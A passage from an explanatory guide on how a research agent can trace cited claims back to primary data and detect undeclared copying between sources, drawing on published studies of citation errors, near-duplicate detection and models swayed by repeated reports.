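Tay compares the spread of invented references to the xkcd comic. The resemblance is close for claims about bixonimania, where a publication repeats an unfounded claim and then serves as its source, but looser for invented references. In the Wikipedia cases, the newspaper article that editors cited was real and contained the claim. An invented reference has no source behind it, which makes the fault easier to prove. A reader could find the BBC's wrong date for the Casio watch, but wouldn't find "Education Governance and Datafication" in the journal where it supposedly appeared.

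However, the origin of a fake reference is often harder to trace. Wikipedia's revision history records when somebody first added the nickname "Brazilian aardvark", but the chatbot session that produced a fake reference is normally private. The reference must have been invented by the date of the earliest paper containing it, but if several models or people produced it separately, it has no single origin.

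AI may speed up the process. Bixonimania reached chatbots within weeks, while the aardvark took nearly two years to reach national newspapers. But these are only two cases, and Osmanovic Thunström's team designed bixonimania to be picked up by language models. Zhao and colleagues' figures add up to more than 12,000 invented references in August 2025, but nobody has measured how many of them another author or agent later relied on.

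Topaz worries most that new models will learn invented references from published papers and repeat them. His team's test has found little sign of this so far. Fifty of the 69 passages had originally been published with an invented reference, and the models almost never reproduced it. Their identifiers matched those of the published fakes in only 0.1% of cases. But most of the contaminated papers date from 2025 or later, after many of the tested models had finished training.

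## How can an agent trace a claim back to primary data?

Greenberg, and later Puy and colleagues, traced claims to their origins largely by hand. A research agent could do the same for the few claims a report depends on. The procedure below combines steps from separate published tools and proposals. None of them carries out the whole trace, so the accuracy of the full procedure is unknown.

1. Write down the exact claim: the quantity, its unit, the population or place, the date, and the strength ("is", "may be", "up to").
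2. Open the cited source, if possible in the version that the citing author would have seen, and check whether the publisher has retracted it.
3. Find the passage that states the claim. If there is none, this branch stops at a dead end.
4. Compare the passage with the claim from step 1 and note every difference.
5. Decide where the passage gets its information. If the document reports its own measurement, survey or first-hand record, the branch has reached data. If it offers neither data nor a citation, the branch stops without data.
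6. Otherwise, follow each citation in the passage and repeat from step 2.
7. When no branches are left, search for primary data outside the chain.

Steps 2 to 6 make a short program, which starts from each source that the report cites:

```
visit(doc, path):
    if doc is in path:            record a loop; return
    if doc is in labels:          return    (another branch opened it)
    if the budget is spent:       labels[doc] = "unfinished"; return
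    if the agent can't read doc:  labels[doc] = "inaccessible"; return

    passage = find(claim, doc)
    if there is no passage:       labels[doc] = "dead end"; return
    note every difference between passage and claim

    if passage reports own data:  labels[doc] = "data"; return
    if passage cites nothing:     labels[doc] = "no data"; return

    labels[doc] = "cites others"
    for each source cited there:  visit(source, path + doc)
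```

The program needs two lists. `path` holds the documents between the report and the current one, so reaching one of them again means the citations form a loop. `labels` holds every document opened so far, on any branch. Reaching one of those again usually means only that two citation chains share a source. A program with a single list of visited documents would stop in both cases, but it would mistake a shared source for a loop.

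Web pages need a separate entry for each version, so that a later edit doesn't turn an ungrounded chain into an apparent loop.

| Label | What the agent found | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The document reports its own data for the claim | Whether the data are any good |
| No data | The document states the claim without data or a citation | Whether the author had evidence and left it out |
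| Dead end | The document doesn't contain the claim | Where the citing author found it |
| Loop | The citations return to a document on the same path | Whether another branch leads out |
| Inaccessible | The agent couldn't read the document | Which of the other labels applies |

### Tracing the depth of Lake Orn

Suppose that an agent's draft gives the depth of Lake Orn as 212 metres and cites the review article (R) and the travel guide (T). The trace opens five documents:

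| Document | What it contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Review (R) | 212 metres, citing B and N | Follow both |
| Book (B) | 212 metres, citing N | Follow |
| Newspaper (N) | 212 metres, no source | No data |
| Travel guide (T) | 212 metres, citing G | Follow |
| Geology paper (G) | The rocks around the lake, no depth | Dead end |

The agent reaches article N through B and doesn't reopen it when R's second citation also leads there. Both branches have now stopped without reaching data, one at N and one at G. Following these citations for longer wouldn't help, because none of the documents cites the depth survey (S). Starting from the encyclopedia wouldn't help either, because its current version cites N.

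The agent can find the survey only through a new search. Searching for "Lake Orn 212 metres" will mostly return more copies of the claim. A search for "Lake Orn depth survey" or "Lake Orn soundings" leaves out the disputed number and names the kind of document that would contain a measurement. This search finds S, which measured 187 metres.

The agent then has to apply the same steps to S. It should check that the survey covers the whole lake, that 187 metres is the greatest depth rather than the average, and that nobody has since raised the water level with a dam. If S passes, the agent has a primary source for 187 metres but none for 212, and it still can't tell where the newspaper got its figure.

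An automatic search for better sources can go wrong here. Sadeghi and Khajavi, in *Lab Notes*, describe CiteVerify, a citation checker for physics reports that looks for a replacement when a source doesn't support the claim it is cited for. If the agent had copied the travel guide's reference to the geology paper into its report, a tool that looked for any page supporting "212 metres" could replace that reference with one to the book. The citation would then pass the check even though the figure was no better grounded.

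### Does the document report its own data?

Step 5 depends on the distinction between first-degree evidence, which a source provides itself, and second-degree evidence, for which the source cites other work. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into a reading tool that extends OpenSciLM, which answers scientific questions from open-access papers. When a reader clicks on a cited sentence, the tool splits it into separate claims and lists excerpts that support or contradict each one, sorted by degree. The reader can expand a second-degree excerpt to see passages from the works it cites. This takes the reader one link further back, though not necessarily to the claim's origin.

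Fifteen graduate and medical students each spent ten minutes examining one claim with the tool and ten minutes examining another with a chatbot that had the same papers loaded. They then rewrote each claim from memory to fit the evidence. A grader who didn't know which one they had used scored the rewritten claims, which averaged 4.00 with the tool and 2.87 with the chatbot. Twelve of the fifteen students expanded at least one second-degree excerpt. The study tested the whole design at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from following citations.

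The sorting by degree was much less successful. GPT-5.1 classified the excerpts, and a doctoral student checked them. Of the excerpts the model had labelled as first-degree support, only 36.4% contained original data or results. Another 40.0% were theory, synthesis or interpretation, and most of the rest were merely on the subject. Of those labelled as second-degree support, 46.8% referred to other sources. A reader can often spot a mistake because a second-degree excerpt has a visible citation. A tracing agent that made the same mistakes would often stop too early and report data where there were none.

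A stricter test would require the agent to copy out both a result and the method that produced it before using the label "data". *Micropublications* has a similar rule in its model of scientific argument, where data support a statement and a description of the method supports the data. A newspaper's statement that "the lake is 212 metres deep" would fail the test because it doesn't say how the depth was measured.

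A passage's position in a paper can also suggest whether it reports the paper's own findings or cites another work. *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking* (Deng, Wang and Stevenson, 2025) used GPT-4o to look for evidence about one claim in 22 full papers. Evidence taken from other works was mostly in the introductions, while the papers' own findings were more common in the results and conclusions. But GPT-4o also placed some evidence in the wrong section, or in sections that didn't exist, so an agent should read the headings from the file itself.

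Deng and colleagues also propose tracing evidence to the date when it first appeared, so that a recent article doesn't make an old result look new. Following every reference would take a lot of work, so they suggest first choosing the "track-worthy" ones by their relevance and purpose. If a sentence says one model beats another and cites three papers, a paper that compares the two models is a better lead than one that only introduces them. *SurveyGen-I* (2025), a system that writes literature surveys, already does something similar. It uses a language model to pick out the citations that point to an original contribution, then adds those papers' abstracts to its material.

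Neither approach is enough to find primary data. An abstract may leave out the figure in question, so an agent can't conclude from the abstract alone that the citation chain ends there. The earliest document to make a claim may contain no data. Deng and colleagues suggest that early studies assume authors follow citation conventions well enough to prevent endless loops, but this assumption fails for editable web pages.

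### Finding the same claim in different words

To find a claim in another document, an agent must recognise it in different wording. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that breaks a chatbot's answer and its source papers into single claims, then matches the claims in the answer to those in the papers. A reader must be able to check each claim against evidence and understand it without the surrounding text. The tool first selects the paper claims that resemble the user's question. A language model then looks for pairs with the same meaning, because a simple measure of similarity can link claims that only share a subject.

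The researchers tested how well the tool extracts claims by comparing its results with two existing collections:

| Collection | Reference claims found (recall) | Extracted claims with a match (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Claims written by a language model | 62% | 69% |
| Claims marked by people in biomedical abstracts | 88% | 63% |

The precision figures are probably too low, since many of the unmatched claims were valid claims that the collections had left out. Recall matters more for tracing, because an agent that overlooks a claim will wrongly report that the chain ends there. Even in the better result, the tool missed about one claim in eight. The agent should therefore search a document's full text for the number in other forms before giving up on it. For example, a book might give the depth of Lake Orn as 696 feet or 116 fathoms. The test didn't measure how often the tool pairs claims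 correctly.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues also asked 26 researchers at NASA to edit text that a language model had written, once with PaperTrail and once with ordinary links to sources. The researchers trusted the model less with PaperTrail (3.68 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.22 with ordinary links). Yet they kept about as much of its text, and they found PaperTrail harder to use. A detailed trace may therefore make readers more sceptical without leading them to fix anything, which is a reason for the agent to correct its own report.

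*Micropublications* proposes saving the matches by putting statements with nearly the same meaning into a "similarity group" and choosing one to represent the group. The group also records who judged the statements to be similar, since another expert might disagree. It can include translations of a statement.

### Catching a change of meaning

A search for the number alone will miss many changes. In the irrigation literature, several authors turned a share of water withdrawals into a share of water consumption and kept the 70%. Comparing the claim part by part exposes the change:

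| Part of the claim | Source | Citing document |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Freshwater withdrawals | Freshwater consumption |
| Value | 70% | 70% |
| Place | World | World |
| Strength | Plain statement | Plain statement |

The value matches, but the data behind it can't support the new claim. The agent can keep following the chain as long as it records the change and doesn't count the data at the end as support for the consumption figure.

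The same comparison prevents false alarms. *A Deep Learning Approach to Mapping Irrigation* (2021) states that irrigation makes up about 85 to 90% of the world's consumptive water use. This doesn't contradict the figure of 70% of withdrawals, because consumptive use and withdrawals are different quantities.

Changes in a claim's strength are easier to overlook. If a source states that irrigation produces "up to 40%" of the world's crops, the true share could be 25%, so a document that cites it for "40%" has turned an upper limit into an estimate. The agent should store words such as "up to", "at least", "about" and "may" as part of the claim. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026), a related paper on training search agents, tests for overstatement separately, after checking whether the claim cites a real document on the right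 subject.

The population can change too. *Micropublications* examines a study that gave the drug rapamycin to mice bred to develop signs of Alzheimer's disease. The study calls these "PDAPP mice" an established model of the disease and cites an earlier paper. When the researchers linked the claim to the exact statement behind it, they found that the statement was about a line of mice called J6. The study used another line, J20, which the earlier paper barely mentions, but the shared name "PDAPP" hid the difference.

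Sometimes a claim changes inside the dataset where its citation chain seems to end. *The Anthropocene by the Numbers* (2021), a collection of figures on human impact, gives agricultural water withdrawal as 1.3 trillion cubic metres a year. According to its notes, one of the two values behind this figure comes from a paper that reports water consumption, which is assumed to equal withdrawal. An agent that read only the table would label the figure as withdrawal data. From the notes, the agent could trace the figure to its two sources.

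Meaning also seems to drift a little when authors rely on intermediaries. In *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025) used a program to score how closely 13 million citing sentences matched the most similar finding in the cited paper, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then compared about 50,000 pairs of papers that cited the same claim. In each pair, one paper cited only the original, and the other also cited an intermediary paper that had cited the original. The papers that also cited an intermediary scored 0.06 lower on average, and their scores tended to be lower when the intermediary's own score was low.

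That is a small difference, and a low score doesn't necessarily mean an error, since authors also generalise or combine findings. But small changes can add up over a long chain even if each one looks acceptable, so the agent should compare every passage with both the previous link and the claim it started from.

The agent should also carry the copied passages from one step to the next instead of its own summaries. In *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019), people summarised medical studies from other people's summaries. Their versions lost more than summaries made directly from the study, especially the outcomes and conclusions, which are the parts usually cited.

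### Recording why a source is cited

An arrow from the travel guide (T) to the geology paper (G) doesn't show what the guide took from it. Shotton (2010), in *CiTO, the Citation Typing Ontology*, provides 23 standard relations for this purpose, which authors or later readers can attach to a citation in a form that programs can read. Four of them would be especially useful for tracing:

| Relation | What it would tell the agent |
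|---|---|
| `usesDataFrom` | Follow this citation first |
| `obtainsBackgroundFrom` | The source may not contain the claim |
| `citesAsAuthority` | Check whether the authority has any data |
| `refutes` | Don't count the source as support |

With these labels, T could truthfully mark its citation of G as background, and a program would detect that the citation doesn't support the depth. The last relation would distinguish citations of critiques of the Hawthorne effect from citations of evidence for it. A citation can have several relations, but each one connects two whole documents, so the agent still has to find the relevant passage.

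The model in *Micropublications* is finer. Its "supports" links join individual statements, data and methods, so a program can follow them from a claim in one paper to the experiment in another. The paper calls such a sequence of citing and cited claims a "claim lineage". For the survey of Lake Orn, the record would run like this:

```
sounding method  → supports →  depth readings
depth readings   → supports →  "Lake Orn is 187 metres deep"
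```

No such record could be made for 212 metres, because nobody has found any readings.

Somebody has to create these records, and authors have had little reason to. *Micropublications* notes that earlier attempts to have them write structured abstracts faltered. An agent could save the links it finds while tracing a claim, so that the next agent wouldn't need to repeat the work. *Do Agents Need a New Kind of Paper?* (2026) describes a service with about a million machine-readable paper records, from which an agent can follow citation links and reopen the original passage. A label is still the judgement of the author, curator or model that added it, so an agent should use it to choose where to look and then read the source.

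### Paywalls, books and translations

Many traces will end at a document that the agent can't open. Kambhamettu and colleagues obtained 74.5% of the works cited in their second-degree excerpts, even after searching by hand for the ones their program missed. If an agent had the same chance of success at each step, it could follow a chain through three more documents only about 41% of the time (0.745³).

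Access to papers varies greatly between subjects. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) cites older studies in which more than 80% of papers in astronomy were free to read, but fewer than 10% in pharmacy and chemical engineering. Recent open-access rules do little for older work, as *RefVerifier* (2026) points out, and claims often originate in older work.

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) tested whether AI tools could find a set of 102 articles. Three online assistants found 40, 16 and 7 of them, and two coding agents found 42 and 15. The tools could find far more with access to a researcher's subscriptions, although one of the coding agents, Claude Code, still found only 39% of the articles published before 2000. Even with a subscription, the citation index Web of Science searches only titles, abstracts and keywords, so it can't find a depth figure in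 the body of a paper.

When the original is behind a paywall, an agent will often find the claim in a free article that repeats it. *The machine use of human beings* (2026) calls this "human mining", where a subscriber reads the paywalled article and restates its findings in a free one. The restatement is useful evidence of what the original contains, but it is secondhand. The agent should cite the article it read and label the original inaccessible.

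A document that an agent can't find may still exist. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a test of how well models detect invented legal citations, describes a GPT-5 agent that couldn't find a court opinion in CourtListener, a database of court records. The agent then found a federal court filing that cited the opinion, but no copy of the opinion on Google Scholar. It correctly concluded that the missing entries didn't prove the opinion was fake. The filing was some evidence that the opinion existed, but only the opinion itself could confirm what the court had decided.

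A search preview shows only a few pages of a book, so if an agent can't find a claim there, it should record the book as inaccessible, not as a dead end. Old books are often scanned as images, and Kambhamettu and colleagues had to leave out one file for this reason. An agent needs text recognition to search such a file, and it should check any important number against the image because the software can misread digits. Editions may also differ, so an agent could record a book's edition, just as Shotton distinguishes a work from its forms, such as a draft, a preprint and the published article.

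For a work in another language, the agent should search in that language and keep the original sentence beside its translation. For example, L'vovich's 1974 forecast, written in Russian, was about grain, so a translation that used "food" or "crops" would make the forecast seem closer to the modern claim than it is.

### Retractions

A citation chain can end at primary data in an article that the publisher has since retracted. Language models often fail to recognize retracted articles from memory. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles. The models said the article had not been retracted in 82 to 88% of cases, and the reasons they gave for correct answers were often wrong. They seldom reported a retraction that had not happened. Across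 34,070 articles that had not been retracted, they made this mistake 28 times from titles and abstracts and 55 times from full texts.

The agent has to look up each paper's current status on the publisher's site or in a database of retractions. This check matters most for the document that contains the data. If an intermediate review has been withdrawn but the experiment it cites is sound, the claim is still grounded, and the agent can cite the experiment directly.

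### How far should the agent search?

Checking one link is fairly quick. CiteVerify reads the abstract first and opens the full text only if the abstract isn't enough to check the claim. Sadeghi and Khajavi report that CiteVerify averaged 4.8 seconds per claim-citation pair over 4,611 pairs, and 5.7 seconds in an earlier configuration. PaperTrail, which compares many claims at once, took around 90 seconds to answer a question.

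The time a full trace takes depends mainly on how often it branches. If every document cites three sources for the claim, an agent that traces it back four steps has to open 120 documents (3 + 9 + 27 + 81), which takes about ten minutes at five seconds each. A fifth step would add 243 more. In practice, many branches lead to the same documents, so the agent can skip much of this work by checking the list of documents it has already opened.

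There is some evidence that looking further back also makes it easier to judge the first link. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning*, asked small language models whether a citation supported its claim. In one version, the model saw only the cited paper. In the others it also saw papers cited by that paper, either unfiltered or limited to the ten most similar to the claim. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on two sets of citations:

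| Model and test set | Cited paper only | With further papers, unfiltered | With the ten most similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, RED | 80.6% | 82.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, S2ORC | 76.8% | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| GLM4-9B, RED | 72.0% | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| GLM4-9B, S2ORC | 76.2% | 68.4% | 78.2% |

The gains from the filtered papers are small, and the RED test has only 50 citations, so a change of two or three points there could come from one or two answers. The unfiltered papers made GLM4-9B much worse on S2ORC. Following the chain also took roughly ten times as long as checking the single link. Wu and colleagues chose the further papers by similarity to the claim, whether or not the cited paper used them as sources for that claim, so their experiment supports careful filtering more than it tests tracing.

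An agent with a limited budget should trace only the claims that would change the report's conclusions if they were wrong. It can begin each trace with the citations most likely to lead to data and reserve part of the budget for the search outside the chain, which was the only step that found a measurement in the Lake Orn case. If it needs to know only whether a claim is grounded, it can stop at the first sound primary source. To count independent sources, it has to finish every branch. Any branch it abandons should keep the label "unfinished", because the documents it didn't read may contain data.

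## How can copying be found when no citation shows it?

A trace of the citations for Lake Orn's depth stops at the newspaper article (N), because its reporter took the figure of 212 metres from the encyclopedia entry (E) without saying so. With the missing arrow restored, the network looks like this:

```
R → B → N
R → N
E → N
N ⇢ E     (copied without credit)
```

The encyclopedia and the newspaper now form a loop with no data in it, so both are ungrounded, as are the book (B) and the review (R). The arrow also means that an agent should next find out where the encyclopedia's first editor got the number, rather than where the reporter got it.

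When no citation shows that one document copied another, an agent has to infer it. The evidence can be shared mistakes, matching text, matching names and numbers, or dates.

### Shared mistakes

If two students give the same odd wrong answers in a test, that suggests copying, whereas the same right answers may only mean that both studied. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma et al., 2009) applies this reasoning to databases and websites.

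Repeated misprints can also reveal copying in reference lists. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!*, examined 4,300 citations of a famous 1973 physics paper and found misprints in 196. Only 45 of the misprints were distinct, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. The researchers put the chance of accidentally repeating someone else's misprint in a four-digit page number at 1 in 10,000. That estimate is too low for a slip in one digit, which can produce only 36 wrong numbers. But even if all 196 misprints were such slips, each wrong number would appear only five or six times on average.

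At most 45 of the 196 authors introduced their own misprint, and the other 151 must have copied theirs. Dividing 45 by 196 gives a first estimate that 23% of citers had read the paper. More careful calculations give 22% and 17%, and the researchers settle on about 20%. They count anyone who consulted the original or a reliable database as a reader, but they also assume that people who copy a reference seldom read the paper. In a later overview, *An introduction to the theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury note that misprinted citations aren't a representative sample, because fewer of them come from readers. A tracing agent can rely on the narrower conclusion that somebody copied the reference, which is a good reason to open the source.

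A shared mistake isn't enough to show which source it was copied from. *Theory of citing* (2011), a further paper on the same misprints, discusses a study by Broadus of 148 papers that cited both a well-known book and an article whose title the book had misquoted. According to *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, 34 of the papers (23%) repeated the error. Broadus assumed that their authors had copied it from the book, but they could also have copied it from another paper that had taken it from the book.

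### Why a shared false value counts for more

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), turned the reasoning about wrong answers into a formula. Suppose that each source gets one fact in five wrong, that every fact has ten equally likely wrong answers, and that a copier takes 80% of its facts from the other source. These are the probabilities for a single fact:

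| The two sources give | If independent | If one copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true value | 0.640 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
| The same false value | 0.004 | 0.161 | 40 |
| Different values | 0.356 | 0.071 | 0.2 |

If two independent sources each have an 80% chance of being right and a 2% chance of giving each of ten possible wrong answers, they will agree on the right answer 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and on a wrong one only 0.4% of the time (10 × 0.02 × 0.02). A source that copies another repeats its mistakes as readily as its correct answers, so a shared mistake is stronger evidence of copying than a shared correct answer.

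Each fact multiplies the odds of copying by the ratio in the last column. If the probability of copying starts at 20%, three shared true values raise it only to 30%, while two shared true values and one shared false value raise it to 94%.

A shared error is stronger evidence of copying when more wrong answers are plausible. A depth could be wrong in hundreds of ways, so a shared wrong depth would normally be strong evidence. But if an old, inaccurate survey had given 212 metres, two independent writers could both have taken that figure from it. Dong and colleagues extend their model to allow for common mistakes of this kind.

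The method also needs to know which values are false, but sources that copy one another can make a false value look true. The researchers' program therefore alternates between estimating which sources copy others and choosing the best-supported values after discounting the copies.

In one example, five sources list the employers of five database researchers. One source is right about all five, and two others copy from a third that makes mistakes. A majority vote gets three employers wrong. In the first round, the program calculates an 87% probability of copying between the perfect source and another that agrees with it on three employers. Once the program has chosen provisional answers and counts those three as true, the probability falls to 18%. Among the real copiers, which share false answers, it stays at 97% or higher. Discounting the copies corrects two of the three mistakes, and giving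 more weight to accurate sources corrects the last one.

The researchers also applied the method to 877 online bookshops, which often disagreed about a book's authors. They checked the covers of 100 books and found that a simple vote among the shops gave the right list of authors for 71% of them. Allowing for copying raised this to 83%, and also allowing for accuracy and similar spellings raised it to 89%. The full method identified 508 pairs of shops that probably shared data, but the researchers checked only the authors' names, so they didn't establish how many of those pairs had really copied. Large shops that others seemed to copy weren't especially reliable. A vote among the ten most copied shops was right for only 58% of the books.

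### Matching text

Two documents that share one number give a program little to compare, but copied passages give it much more. The usual method splits each document into overlapping runs of words called shingles. The Jaccard similarity of two documents is the number of shingles they share, divided by the number that occur in either one:

```
J(A, B) = shingles in both A and B / shingles in A or B or both
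```

Suppose the encyclopedia has the sentence "Lake Orn is 212 metres deep and never freezes in winter", and the newspaper changes "never" to "rarely". Each sentence has seven five-word shingles, and three appear in both. The similarity is 3/11, or 0.27. Changing one word lowers the similarity this much only because the text is so short. In a 400-word article, the same change would leave a similarity of about 0.98.

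Comparing every pair among 200,000 articles would take 20 billion comparisons. MinHash reduces the work by giving each document a short signature. A hash function assigns a number to every shingle, and the program keeps the smallest number for each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity, so with 64 such functions, the share of matching numbers estimates that similarity. Locality-sensitive hashing then sorts the signatures into groups so that the program compares only documents likely to match.

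Metales and colleagues, who showed that repeated reports can sway language models, ran a near-copy detector on 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019. It compared the first 2,000 characters of each article and flagged pairs with a similarity of at least 0.6. The detector linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the full collection, so many articles' matches were missing. In a labelled sample of 150 pairs, 52 were wire stories from news agencies, the most common kind of copy. Another 40 came from newspapers with the same owner, and 22 from other syndicated material.

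To find out what the detector misses, the researchers made two kinds of copies from 200 articles. For the first, they removed the agency credit, the first line and the last 30% of the text, as a local newspaper might. The detector caught 92% of these copies. For the second, they had a language model, phi4, reword each article while keeping every fact, name and number. The detector caught none of phi4's rewrites, and none of the rewrites by two other models.

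Ordinary editing can also defeat text matching. Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2022), in *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*, had people group articles from old American newspapers by the wire story they came from. Pairs from the same story had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.23 for five-word shingles, because editors had shortened the stories and the software that converted the scans to text had made mistakes. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the human grouping, hashing scored 73.7. A neural network trained to recognise reprints scored 91.5, and adding a second network to examine the closest matches raised this to 93.7.

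### The same content in new words

A rewritten article usually keeps the names, dates and figures of the original, while a reporter who investigates independently tends to find new ones. The entity-novelty test of Metales and colleagues uses this difference. For an earlier report *o* and a later report *r*, a program lists the named entities and quotations in each. Entities here include people, places, organisations, dates and quantities. The novelty of *r* is the share of its items that are missing from *o*:

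```
novelty(r, o) = items in r but not in o / items in r
```

The test treats *r* as a copy if its novelty is below 0.4. Suppose the newspaper article mentions Lake Orn, its depth of 212 metres, a nearby village and the mayor, and the encyclopedia mentions all of these except the mayor. The article's novelty is 1/4, or 0.25, so the test marks it as a copy. If the reporter had also quoted a fisherman and given the date of a boat race, the novelty would be 3/6, or 0.5. The test would then miss the copying, even though the depth came from the encyclopedia.

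The results for different kinds of report show how much these additions matter:

| Later report | Number tested | Marked as a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite by phi4 | 200 | 91% |
| Rewrite by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 200 | 90% |
| Rewrite by Llama 3.2 | 200 | 81% |
| Rewrite by phi4 with invented details | 200 | 74% |
| Published article drawing on the same source | 63 | 17% |
| Independent report of the same event | 100 | 1% |

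The test works well on rewrites by a model told to keep every name. It finds few of the articles in which journalists reworked a wire story or press release, because the journalists usually added their own material. The researchers chose published pairs with a Jaccard similarity below 0.2, so the text detector, which has a threshold of 0.6, would have missed all of these articles.

Text overlap still worked better than the entity tests on the published articles when the researchers used it to rank pairs instead of applying the threshold. It ranked a pair with a shared source above an independent pair 90% of the time, compared with 61 to 63% for the entity tests. Some journalists had kept long passages from the source. An agent could therefore use both measures and investigate moderate text overlap even when it is too small for an automatic match.

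Neither measure identifies what a report claims. One article may report that a minister confirmed a contract, and another that the minister denied it. Because both name the same minister and contract, the entity test would give them the same score as two articles that agree.

### Which document came first?

Similarity between two sources doesn't show which one copied the other, and the formula of Dong and colleagues gives the same result in either direction. Differences in accuracy can provide a clue. If a bookshop is right about 90% of the books that only it lists but about 50% of those it shares with a second shop, it probably copied the shared listings.

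Dates are usually better evidence. The revision history of the Lake Orn entry would show that the figure of 212 metres was added before the newspaper article appeared, and that the citation of the article was added afterwards. But as with Dave Gorman's hitchhike, the dates alone don't prove that the reporter copied the entry, since both could have taken the figure from an older source.

A mistake that was on the page only briefly can show which source copied the other. Suppose the entry misspelled the nearby village's name for nine days, and the newspaper printed the same misspelling during that time. The shared mistake suggests that one copied the other, and the revision history helps suggest which.

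When sources change often, a program can look for copying in their history of changes. In *Truth Discovery and Copying Detection in a Dynamic World*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava collected listings of Manhattan restaurants from 12 websites every week from January to March 2009. Their model compares when each site adds or removes a restaurant. It can infer that a site copies at some times and collects its own data at others, or that it switches to copying a different site. FoodBuzz appeared to have copied listings, some of them out of date, from several other sites.

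A site that always updates late can look like a copier even if it does all its own checking, so the model also considers how complete, accurate and quick each site is. A copier can also be mistaken for an independent site. Berti-Equille and colleagues point out that a copier that updates only occasionally can have data quite different from the original's at any given moment.

Publication dates need similar care. The earliest copy in a collection may not be the original, which may be missing from the collection. A wire story can also appear on a client newspaper's site before it appears on the agency's own.

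Neither of the two models by Dong and colleagues covers a loop like the one at Lake Orn. The first assumes that copying is never circular, and the second leaves out sources that copy each other at the same time. The first model's accuracy hardly changed when Dong and colleagues tested it on sources that each copied half their facts from the other. But each of those sources copied different facts, whereas E and N depend on each other for the same one. Here too, giving each version of the entry its own node removes the loop.

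### False matches and independent reports that look alike

Treating two independent reports as copies discards real evidence. Of the 150 pairs in the labelled sample from the news detector, 27 were false matches, all from standard text such as login pages, paywall notices and report templates. Removing every line that occurred in at least 20 articles raised the share of correct matches from 82% to 97%, but the detector then missed 7 of the 123 real copies.

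Errors can spread when a program joins pairs of similar articles into larger groups. If article A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up in one group even if A and C have little in common. *A Massive Scale Semantic Similarity Dataset of Historical English* (2023) describes safeguards against this in a program that groups old newspaper articles. The program gives less weight to links between articles whose dates are far apart and splits groups that only a few links hold together. It also discards groups of more than 50 articles if they have more than five different dates.

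Sources can also resemble each other because they are accurate. Two careful bookshops will list the same authors for most books, and two reporters at a press conference will use the same quotation. Silcock and colleagues told their annotators not to count articles as copies merely because they contained the same quotation.

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that a program given only the reports cannot always tell whether one was copied from another. The same two agreeing reports could have been written independently or by copying, but they justify more confidence if they are independent.

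Bara also measured how badly a similarity test can go wrong. A language model estimated an invented company's revenue from short memos, and each group of four estimates came from either one memo or four independent ones. A separate program then wrote explanations for the estimates in either similar or different wording, without changing the estimates. The test counted sources by grouping similar explanations. Changing the wording altered its average count by 1.4 sources, whereas changing the number of memos from one to four altered it by only 0.04.

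The experiment was designed to mislead the test, so these errors aren't typical of ordinary reports. But they show why an agent should use similarity to choose which documents to investigate and then look for stronger evidence, such as a shared mistake or an agency credit.

### Keeping one report from each group of copies

Once an agent has grouped the copies, it can show a model only the earliest report from each group. Metales and colleagues tested this with 15,084 real news articles into which they had inserted true and false claims. Their program used both text matching and the entity test. Two fairly small models, phi4 and Llama 3.2, then judged each claim from either all the reports or one per group. The table gives the share of claims that they accepted:

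| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per group | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, in reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| False, in AI rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| False, in AI rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| False, from coordinated outlets | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

Removing copies greatly reduced the number of copied and rewritten lies that both models accepted. The result for reprints is partly circular, because the researchers had used the same text detector to find those reprints. The results for rewrites don't have this problem.

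With the filter, phi4 rejected few of the true claims it had previously accepted, but Llama rejected about three in ten. Repetition had led Llama to accept true claims as well as false ones. The filter also helps less when a model already accepts claims based on a single report. In an earlier simulation with reprints, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 75% of the false claims when given all the reports and 65% when given only one per group.

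The researchers also tried a rule that used no judge and accepted any claim backed by two separate groups. It accepted only half of the true claims, because in this test the other half came from a single source. It also accepted 45% of the false claims in rewrites with invented details and nearly all of the false claims from coordinated outlets.

Such a rule is fragile because one missed copy looks like a second source. A detector that catches 92% of copies and misses the rest at random has a 57% chance of missing at least one copy in a group of ten (1 − 0.92¹⁰). Misses may be less random in practice. The researchers had phi4 rewrite each of 20 articles ten times, and the entity test missed 6% of the rewrites. If those misses were random, 46% of the articles would have had at least one missed rewrite, but only 15% did, which suggests that some articles are harder to match than others.

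Filtering works best on individual claims rather than whole sources. Dong and colleagues warn against ignoring everything from a source that copies, because it may have checked some facts or added new ones. If the Lake Orn reporter copied the depth but interviewed the mayor, the article is still a source for what the mayor said. An agent should also keep the reports it filters out, in case a supposed copy turns out to be independent.

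### Sources that coordinate without copying

Methods for detecting copied text fail when two outlets agree to publish the same false story but write it separately. In the test with real articles, filtering reduced phi4's acceptance of such claims by one percentage point and did not reduce Llama's.

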